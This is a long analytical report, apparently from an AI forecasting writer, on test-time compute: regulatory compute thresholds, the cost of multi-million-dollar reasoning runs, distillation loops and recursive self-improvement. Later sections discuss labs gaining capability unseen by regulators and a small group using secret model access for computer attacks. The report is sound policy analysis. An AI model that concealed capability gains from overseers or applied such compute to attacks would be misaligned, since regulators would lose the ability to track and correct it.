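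Ruiloba Portilla defends training-compute thresholds, which matter to MIRI because its proposed halt would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. He argues from the plateaus in his data that training compute still limits what thinking can add, though he accepts that regulators should allow for the possible jump when they set the thresholds. But his training figures for most closed models are outside estimates, and he didn't study repeated attempts with a checker. Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest trade between training and inference compute in that setting, which is also the closest to an automated search for flaws in software.

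The thresholds can also catch too many models. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that a threshold that covered a handful of models when the Act passed might soon stop serving its purpose. Raising the threshold to exclude ordinary models could also exclude more models that think for a long time.

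Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps $10^{24}$ FLOP, for models trained to use large budgets. Regulators could also replace the proxy with tests of ability at a generous budget, which the AI Act would allow and the California law wouldn't. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. This works only where the company runs the model itself, because nobody can enforce a maximum on a model whose weights are public. Even then, a cap on each call does little when an agent makes hundreds of calls for one task.

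### The forecasts a warning depends on

A regulator can use large token budgets as a warning about the next model only if projections from small budgets to large ones hold for the same model. This is the easiest forecast to check. An evaluator can fit a curve to runs of up to 5 million tokens, record the predicted success rate at 50 million, and then do the larger runs. If the predictions fail when the budget grows by a factor of 10, regulators should not trust them over a factor of 10,000.

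The exchange rate also has to hold from one model to the next, separately for each kind of task. Evaluators could test this on existing models by using GPT-5.4's scores at several hundred times the usual budget to predict GPT-5.5's scores at the usual budget. ARC-AGI-3, where the best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 30% in July, would be a harder test. If the March models had still scored near zero with 600 times the budget, those results would have failed to predict one of the largest gains of the year.

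An exchange rate can't account for a new method. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another, and neither $T$ nor a deliberate change in $C$ explained the gap. Testers can reduce this problem by using the best scaffolds available, but they can't use scaffolds that haven't been invented yet. A warning from today's models is therefore a lower bound on what the next ones will do.

The forecast must also be ready before the next model is released. Noam Brown says the only way to be certain what a model can do in a month is to run it for a month, which is a third to a half of the time between releases. He finds this reassuring, because models that need long runs to do their best work can't improve themselves overnight. Parallel attempts weaken that reassurance, as does his remark that each release can cut the cost of a result like the Erdős disproof 10- to 100-fold, which means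 a result that takes a month of thinking now may take a day two releases later.

Falling costs also limit how long a tester can dismiss an ability as too expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, in reply to Ord, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that, for a given score on one broad index, it falls 73-fold a year, or 27-fold without an outlier. At those rates, a dangerous task that needs $10 million of test-time compute today would cost between $140,000 and $370,000 in a year, and between $2,000 and $14,000 the year after.

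## How much test-time compute remains unspent

The overhang view depends on a large gap between what people usually spend on a question and what they could usefully spend. Developers and evaluators have recently published the costs of some very long runs, mostly in mathematics, so it is possible to estimate that gap.

### From a penny to millions of dollars

In an interview about o1 that TubeGraph summarises, Noam Brown said that a ChatGPT query cost about a penny and that people would pay millions of dollars for solutions to critical problems. He therefore saw room for spending per query to grow by eight orders of magnitude, from a penny to $1 million, though the upper figure is his guess about what buyers would pay.

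OpenAI has since spent about that much on one question. On 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems (mathematical questions with a $1 million prize each), the company set a new internal model to work on those still open. For one of them, it announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down. The work used roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars" by its executives' estimate, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison quotes company figures of 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens for this problem, and 300 billion tokens for all the problems it tried. He calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about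 $6.5 million.

Typical safety evaluations cost under $100, according to the slides for Noam Brown's 2026 lecture *RL for LLMs*. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens when it had Claude look for weaknesses in cryptography.

| Task | Cost | Multiple of a penny |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT query without reasoning | about $0.01 | 1 |
| Typical safety evaluation | under $100 | up to 10,000 |
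| Anthropic's cryptography search | $100,000 | 10 million |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run | about $6.5 million | 650 million |

Someone has therefore already reached the top of Noam Brown's range, but only on one question. The run also doesn't show that an older model could have done the same with more compute, since OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* describes the model used as "significantly more capable" than Astra.

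Some hard problems take little money to solve. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results that an early version of Astra had found on long-standing open problems. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison read the figure as $2,000 for each problem and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. The cost of a typical solution depends on that number.

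### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that counts failures as well as successes. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

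GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none. Epoch then ran Astra again, less systematically and often with more money. Across all attempts it solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
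| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős Problem 1, from 1931, is about how tightly one can pack a set of whole numbers if every selection from the set must have a different sum. Astra found that one can pack them more tightly than Erdős had conjectured.

Epoch spent over $220,000 on all of Astra's attempts, about 11 times the roughly $20,000 cost of the official run, and got three more solutions. The successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Most of the rest went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved.

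The share of conjectures solved rose from 3% to 7% as average spending rose about tenfold, from $300 to about $3,200 per conjecture. That gain of about four percentage points is weak evidence of how the share solved generally changes with spending. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper that describes the test, warn against treating the extra attempts as a score. Epoch changed the agent's setup between attempts and gave some conjectures more tries than others. The extra money also paid for both longer attempts and more of them. Astra's $1,384 solution to problem 1 needed a long attempt, whereas problem 548 took three tries to get one success at $363.

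Even the starting point is uncertain, because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test. Epoch's software counted spending at Sol's prices, which are about half as high, so failed attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by leaving out the $405 solution to problem 1, which came from the official run. Without the correction, Astra solved three conjectures at a limit of about $560, and the run probably cost nearer $37,000 than $20,000. Astra's budget display also showed about half of its true spending, so it may have paced itself badly for a $300 limit.

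The failures are weak evidence about any single conjecture, since three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. But if all 56 conjectures had the same success rate, the 172 failures together would put it below about 1.7%. At the average cost of roughly $1,100 per attempt, a solution would then cost more than $60,000. The conjectures surely differ in difficulty, so some may be much cheaper to solve, and Astra may be unable to solve others at any price.

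By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page. OpenAI solved many of them that month in a single release of over 700 proofs. If each proof had cost as much as the Navier–Stokes run, the 700 would have cost about $4.5 billion, so OpenAI must have found most of them for far less. A better model probably explains more of these results than a bigger budget does, though nobody has tested whether Astra could have found the same proofs with more money.

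### What limits spending

Serial speed limits how fast anyone can spend money on one line of thought. Astra's successful Erdős attempts cost about $15 an hour, and at that rate a single agent would need more than seven years to spend $1 million. Spending it in a week would take about 400 agents working in parallel.

OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents wrote as much in 88 hours as one agent at the same speed would have written in 100 years. Noam Brown points out in his slides that extra agents usually use compute less efficiently than one long chain. However, these agents sent one another 2.7 million messages, so some could build on what others had found. Such communication may be how developers get around part of the serial limit, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate.

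Work that depends on the physical world involves waiting that neither money nor more agents can remove. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown called waiting time perhaps the strongest argument for long timelines. A drug meant to lengthen life takes years to test, however quickly a model designs it.

**Chips** limit how many large runs can happen at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that chips shipped through 2027 will have the memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at a time on leading models, enough for 3,300 to 17,000 teams the size of OpenAI's. But developers already use those chips to train models and serve customers, so each large run would displace other work.

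Long contexts make the shortage worse. A chip has to keep a representation of an agent's whole context in fast memory, so an agent on a long task takes up room that could serve many short conversations. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will come soon, particularly for long-context tasks, and will raise the price of the best models for people willing to pay.

Checking costs money too, even in mathematics. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. A later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because somebody had to prove a deep existing result from scratch. An agent in Epoch's test has to pay for both finding a proof and writing it in Lean from one $300 budget, so the test may substantially understate the agent's mathematical ability.

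Spending more on compute may not help when a model lacks a skill and there is no checker for its answers. Noam Brown told No Priors that models had made the algorithms from his doctoral work on poker about 1,000 times faster. When he asked for an algorithm better than any published by people, they failed even when given a lot of time. He thought a more constrained setup might eventually find one, at considerable expense.

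Users choose to spend little test-time compute, and Noam Brown thinks the amount is about right, because few people want to ask a question and wait a week for the reply. They get more from a quick answer and a follow-up question.

### Falling prices and rising bills

The gap also closes as a given level of ability gets cheaper. The price per token at an equal level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, although the fall varied by task. Price per token can mislead, because a reasoning model may use many more tokens for the same answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore collected the prices of running whole benchmarks in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of a given score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much recent progress had required more expensive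 models. Last year's best score can get cheaper even while this year's best score costs more than last year's did at the time.

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much the second trend matters. Ord thinks reinforcement learning mainly helps models use longer outputs, which users must pay for each time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It compares two OpenAI models that each scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold, which is equivalent to a fivefold fall per year.

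Epoch itself has doubts about the trend. Very small models may never become good agents, however well developers train them, and small models that imitate larger ones seem brittle outside benchmarks. If so, part of the measured fall in price is an artefact of the benchmarks.

Noam Brown expects costs to fall much faster. His slides suggest that an ability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, whereas at Epoch's rate it would still cost $100,000 to $200,000. The estimates may differ because Brown has in mind problems at the very edge of a model's ability, while Epoch uses average scores over whole benchmarks. On a problem at the edge, the old model may need thousands of attempts and the new one only a few, so the cost drops sharply. A benchmark average includes many easier problems whose cost falls more slowly.

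Falling prices also give buyers a reason to put off using more test-time compute. A company that needs an answer worth $1 million but can wait a year has little reason to pay $500,000 for it now. The buyers most likely to spend heavily are those who can't wait, such as a company racing a competitor to a result or an attacker whose opportunity will close.

### Larger tasks or more compute per task

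The bill for running an agent can rise without anyone using up the reserve of unspent test-time compute. Suppose a software engineer costs $120 an hour and last year's agent did one-hour tasks for $12, a tenth of the engineer's cost. This year's agent does ten-hour tasks. The invented figures below show two ways this could have happened.

| Agent | Task | Engineer's cost | Agent's cost | Agent's cost as a share |
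|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 1 hour | $120 | $12 | 10% |
| This year's, larger task at the same efficiency | 10 hours | $1,200 | $120 | 10% |
| This year's, more compute per hour of work | 10 hours | $1,200 | $1,200 | 100% |

Developers could repeat the improvement in the middle row indefinitely without pricing the agent out of the market. In the last row, they have used up the agent's tenfold cost advantage over the engineer, so another gain of the same kind would make the agent ten times as expensive as the engineer.

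In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord tried to find out which kind of growth was happening, using a METR chart of cost against time horizon for 2025 models. He divided the cost of each task by the hours a person would need to do it. Every model had a "sweet spot", the budget at which its work was cheapest per hour of human work. Up to that budget, doubling the spending more than doubles the length of task a model can do. Beyond it, costs rise faster than task length, as in the last row of the table.

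At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for the human engineers on the chart. The models cost much more near the limits of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon, the task length at which it failed half the time. As Ord reads the data, models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. If so, METR's trend shows what is possible at increasingly impractical prices.

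He calls this moderate evidence. The chart covered only a few models, and METR's estimates of some OpenAI models' prices may have been several times too high. METR also didn't tune its agents to work cheaply. It recorded how far each agent had got after spending a given amount, so an agent that submits its answer only at the end appears to have achieved nothing at every smaller budget.

Epoch's price trend suggests that no single ability would cost more than human labor for long. If prices fell five- to tenfold a year, o3's $350 an hour would drop below the human wage of $120 in about six to eight months. Ord could still be right about the frontier, because each new ability might start further above the human wage than the last and so take longer to become affordable.

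By the same comparison, spending on open problems in mathematics can rise a great deal before it exceeds what people would have cost. Astra's most expensive Erdős solution cost as much as 12 hours of an engineer's time. Even $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes would pay for about 27 years of one engineer's work, and mathematicians have worked on that question for roughly 90 years. In everyday software work, the 2025 models had almost no room for more spending at the top of their range.

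### Who could release the reserve, and on how many tasks

A leading developer can use up the unspent test-time compute for a single checkable problem in days. OpenAI's agents had a Navier-Stokes proof four days after the company began work on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that only organisations able to spend on that scale can repeat such results.

There is enough compute for sudden progress on dozens of problems, perhaps hundreds, but not on a large share of the economy's work. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or close to $40 billion a year. At list prices, a run on the scale of Navier–Stokes would cost what Anthropic spends in about an hour and a half. Runs of that size on all 68 Erdős conjectures would cost about $440 million, or four days'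 spending. A thousand such runs would take two months' spending, during which the company could train no models and serve no customers.

Most of the gap seems likely to close more steadily. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the price of a given ability also falls five- to tenfold a year, the amount of that work they can buy grows 15- to 40-fold a year, or 1.2 to 1.6 orders of magnitude. If the number of questions stayed the same, the average budget per question would take five to seven years to rise through the eight orders of magnitude in Noam Brown's range. The number of questions will grow, so the average budget will rise more slowly, and on many questions it would level off long before $1 million.

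Steady growth doesn't cover the case of a small group with secret access to a strong model and a lot of chips. The group could use its compute on the few tasks where success matters most, and outsiders would learn of this only from the result. Computer attacks fit this description best, because an attacker can check at once whether the attack worked.

### Measurements that would settle it

Adamczewski and Bloom want someone to measure how the number of solutions grows with the budget per attempt and the number of attempts. One model with one agent setup could make three attempts at each of the 68 conjectures at each of three budgets per attempt: $300, $3,000 and $30,000. This would cost at most about $6.8 million, roughly what the Navier–Stokes run would have cost at list prices. The result would show whether the number of conjectures Astra solves is still rising at 100 times the standard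 budget.

Outsiders can't tell whether multi-million-dollar runs are isolated events or already routine unless developers publish how much they spend on failures and how many tasks they run at each budget. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every few months, and reporting the cost of each alongside the cost of having a person do it, would show how long a new ability stays expensive.

The most direct test of the overhang would be to run older models on the 17 Erdős conjectures that now have solutions. Epoch reports that those of its evaluated models that have published training cutoffs were trained on data from no later than June 2026, before any of the conjectures had been solved. GPT-5.5 scored zero at $300. Giving it one attempt at each conjecture, with a $30,000 limit per attempt, would cost up to about $500,000. If it solved most of them, a publicly available model already had a lot of unused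 ability months before the proofs appeared. If it solved none, the gains probably came from better models.

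## Whether extra thinking can be trained back into the model

Repeating a run like the one OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes would cost millions of dollars again. The spending would be worth far more if a developer could keep the gain by training a model on the run's output. Gains that now disappear when the compute budget returns to normal would then accumulate from one model to the next, and progress could be rapid even if capability rises smoothly with test-time compute.

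### Iterated distillation and amplification

The procedure that would do this is called iterated distillation and amplification, and each round has three steps:

1. The developer gives a model a large test-time compute budget, so that it produces better answers than it usually can. This is amplification.
2. The developer trains a successor to give those better answers directly, without the large budget. This is distillation.
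3. The successor gets the large budget in its turn. It starts from a higher level, so it can reach answers that its predecessor couldn't, and the developer trains the next model on those.

The successor may be the same network with more training, or a new and larger one. Christiano described the idea in 2017 as part of his work on AI safety, and Thomas Anthony and colleagues arrived at it independently the same year. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used it to learn Go from random play, going through roughly 1,160 rounds in 40 days by Ord's calculation. Its final version had an estimated rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it played without searching. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s.

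A loop like this doesn't have to accelerate. Suppose each tenfold increase in test-time compute adds $b$ points, the large budget is $m$ times the usual one, and training keeps a share $f$ of the gain. After $n$ rounds, the score at the ordinary budget is

$$S_n = S_0 + n f b \log_{10} m.$$

With $b = 10$, a 100-fold budget and half the gain kept, each round adds 10 points. If every round takes three months, the score rises by a steady 40 points a year. Progress speeds up only if the rounds get shorter or the gain per round grows, and it tapers off if the gain shrinks. The table assumes a scale with no maximum score.

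| What changes from round to round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 points in 15 months | 100 points in 30 months | 40 points a year |
| Each round takes 20% less time | 50 points in 10 months | 100 points in 13 months | Any score within 15 months |
| Each round gains 20% less | 34 points in 15 months | 45 points in 30 months | Never more than 50 points |

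At an exchange rate of 1.4, half the gain from a 100-fold budget equals roughly a fivefold increase in training compute, or eight to nine months of progress at Aschenbrenner's pace. Such a loop would therefore be almost three times as fast as ordinary progress if each round took three months, but slower if each took a year.

### Gwern's argument

In January 2025 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that much of the value of a model like o1 lies in producing training data for its successors, a point he thought most discussion of o1 had missed. Every problem that o1 solves can become an example for o3. When o1 reaches the right answer after many failed attempts, the developer can cut out those attempts and train the next model on what remains. He compared extra thinking to a stimulant, which raises the score at once but soon stops helping. Beyond that point a developer needs a smarter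 model, and can use the data from the long runs to train one.

This gives a company a reason to keep its best models to itself. If a new model costs 1,000 times the usual amount to run, the company can use its chips for another round of training instead of selling answers. A later model might then have the same ability at 100 times the usual cost, and one after that at 10 times. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had bothered to release o1-pro, its most expensive version.

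He was much less sure that the loop would lead to general intelligence. Go has rules that determine who won, but there is no similar test of whether a new theorem is valuable. He expected the method to level off in areas without such a test, and didn't expect skill at programming to make a model brilliant at booking plane tickets. He couldn't see how o1 and o3 justified OpenAI's apparent confidence, and wondered whether the company was wrong or knew something he didn't. Another commenter thought OpenAI was probably wrong about how far its curves would carry over to other subjects, but that mastering mathematics and programming would still be massive for AI progress.

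Others in the discussion asked Gwern where the feedback comes from. If another model judges the answers, the loop can't improve the model beyond the judge's ability. Even a checkable final answer may not be enough. One participant said o1 got the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every question of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. A loop that rewarded those answers would also reinforce the bad proofs.

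### Ways the loop could stall

Ord thinks it is "not at all clear" that the loop will work for language models. The gains from distillation may level off quickly, or each round may need a larger model than the last, which would bring back much of the cost of ordinary scaling. The loop may need too many rounds, or each round may take too long, and the engineering may take years. The loop may also work only in mathematics and programming. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any company use the method successfully on language models, which he took as a reason for caution.

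Money is probably not the main obstacle. Suppose a developer has a model make 100 attempts at each of a million problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. That is a trillion tokens, which would cost about $50 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, less than Anthropic spends on compute in half a day. Finding a million problems that are hard enough to be useful and easy enough to check may be more difficult.

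The theorems about written steps also suggest that a successor answering at once can't perform an arbitrarily long chain of dependent operations, however good its training data. It can learn facts, shortcuts and better first guesses. But for problems that need many steps in order, distillation could shorten the chain but not remove it.

### What happened when researchers tried

*From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that researchers use "self-improvement" for several different things, including a model revising its own answer while it runs and training on data that the model generated. Of these two, only training changes the weights and so can carry the gain into the next model.

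Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1. That would be the closest a leading company has come to completing a full round of the loop. But o3's reasoning training also used ten times as much compute as o1's, so its higher scores don't show how much the o1 data contributed.

Distilling a large reasoning model into a small one is much better established, and DeepSeek did it with R1. The large model writes out its reasoning and answers, and the developer trains the small model to imitate them. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the small models can inherit their teacher's long and partly unnecessary chains. Each token then takes less compute, but the small model still has to deliberate. A loop of repeated improvement needs what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls long-to-short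 distillation, in which a model learns to reach the same solutions with less thinking.

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without thinking first. One copy of a model with 4 billion weights, the teacher, saw a problem together with its own chain of thought, while a second copy, the student, saw only the problem. As the student wrote its answer, training pushed its prediction for each token towards the teacher's. Training used only problems that the teacher had solved correctly. The table shows the results when the student had to absorb the whole chain.

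| Version of the model | School word problems | Tokens | Graph colouring | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking, before training | 86% | 260 | 29% | 1,500 |
| With thinking (the teacher) | 94% | 2,300 | 92% | 6,000 |
| Without thinking, after training | 92% | about 290 | 12% | 70 |

On the word problems, the student kept six of the eight points that thinking had added, while using about an eighth as many tokens as the teacher. In the notation above, $f$ was about 0.75 for a budget nine times the usual one.

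Graph colouring means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, and it usually takes trial and error. On this task, the student did worse after training than before. Students that had to absorb only 30% to 70% of the chain did much better, and beat the teacher by four or five points. But they still wrote half to two-thirds as many tokens as the teacher, which was at least twice as many as the untrained student wrote. This fits the idea that training can shorten a long chain without eliminating it.

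The experiment covered one round, with small models and fairly easy problems. It doesn't show whether the trained student, if also given a long thinking budget, would have outperformed the teacher by enough to make another round worthwhile.

Some recent methods try to strengthen the teacher copy by showing it a correct solution, or the error messages from a failed program, which may take less compute than other approaches. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions without that help. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that one such method did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on unseen programming problems. It changed the scores of three models by −2.5, −0.5 and −9.9 points, whereas reinforcement learning added 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. The method had appeared to do better in earlier tests, but those used the same problems as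 training and held back only some of the test cases.

The same method could sharply raise a model's score in one subject while lowering its scores in others. Training on chemistry questions raised one model's chemistry score from 41% to 78%, compared with 69% from reinforcement learning. But its scores in biology, materials science, physics and tool use fell by about 17 points on average, while reinforcement learning did not lower them. Repeating this training for many rounds might make the model more and more specialized.

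Adhinarta and colleagues examined a related method for mathematics and found that showing the teacher the solution hardly changed its predictions. Most of the gain came from having a teacher in thinking mode train a student that answered without thinking. So some of the benefit of deliberation passed into the quick mode, as it did for Kalwar and colleagues, but the training only transferred an ability the model already had.

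To keep improving, a model must still gain from long thinking after each round of training. *InftyThink+* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence. Its model reasoned in rounds, summarising its progress after each and continuing from the summary. Before reinforcement learning, its accuracy on competition mathematics stopped rising after a few rounds. After the training, accuracy was higher at every round and kept rising for longer, although the first few rounds still brought most of the gain. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from extra compute is also encouraging.

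It is also unclear whether imitation can raise a model's general ability. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) reports experiments in which open models learned from ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitations as equal to ChatGPT's answers or better. But more imitation data did little to close the remaining gap, and the models got worse at some things, including factual questions. They had learned ChatGPT's style, and one confidently written answer was completely inaccurate. Larger base models brought steady improvement, and training for one narrow task could add a new ability efficiently.

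In Snell's comparison of long thinking with a larger model, thinking was the better use of compute when the model would write few tokens compared with the number it read in pre-training. That favours a training loop, which generates each answer once, over a product that serves millions of people. But extra pre-training worked better on the hardest questions, which a loop has to solve to keep improving the model.

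### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Models can also improve their successors by doing AI research. They might find a better training method, for instance, and the next model would benefit even if it never saw a word of their reasoning. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback would make progress accelerate with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

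$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per point} \times \text{points from better algorithms} > 1.$$

They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate from past growth rates that the return to research is about 1, meaning that 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient in the long run. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point makes AI research at least about 15% ($1/6.5$) more productive.

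Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. The gain would have had to be about tenfold to meet the condition.

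Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed things up a great deal. If every unit of progress led to another 0.6 units (9% divided by 15%), the total would be

$$1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots = 2.5$$

units for each one that people and chips produced from outside the loop. METR's estimate that ability at Anthropic has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is therefore compatible with feedback below the threshold. In that case, progress would slow down again if Anthropic stopped adding researchers and chips.

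Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, but they also think the feedback is getting stronger, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Much of the information missing from the calibration is known only inside AI companies, such as the share of research spending that goes to running models. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's economists say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

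The paper also explains how an acceleration could run out. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve, and progress would stall until somebody improved the other process. The paper calls this kind of short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. It predicts the largest gains in work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, so AI might improve much faster at programming and mathematics while its usefulness in the rest of the economy grew at the old pace.

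In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. This result is more dramatic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, partly because higher output pays for more research. The two papers are compatible, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback from today's partial automation, while Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is already fully automated.

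### Small steps that outsiders don't see

A loop inside a company can advance in small steps and still surprise everyone else. Suppose the public record on the index normally rises 15 points a year. A company starts level with the record, gains 2.5 points a month by training each model on the last one's long thinking, and releases nothing for a year. Then it releases the twelfth model, 30 points higher. By AI Impacts' formula, the size of the jump is

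$$\frac{30}{15} - 1 = 1 \text{ year}.$$

The public saw two years of progress in a day, although staff had seen it as twelve modest improvements. That is still far short of a ten-year discontinuity, which would need a gain of 165 points in that year. Rivals' releases in the meantime would also raise the public record and make the jump smaller.

Companies use models before the public can. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the daily cost of its median researcher's AI use stayed near $150 into July 2026, then rose to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the public was only several weeks behind, although the gap can be longer for a model a company decides not to sell.

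Ord worries that a company could raise the intelligence of its leading models substantially without anyone outside knowing. Thinking done during training counts towards the EU AI Act's compute threshold, but it triggers oversight only once a model is on the European market. Policymakers couldn't try the hidden models, and they wouldn't know whether progress was speeding up or whether they needed emergency measures. He suggests requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term. METR's study of Anthropic shows what access to unreleased models can add.
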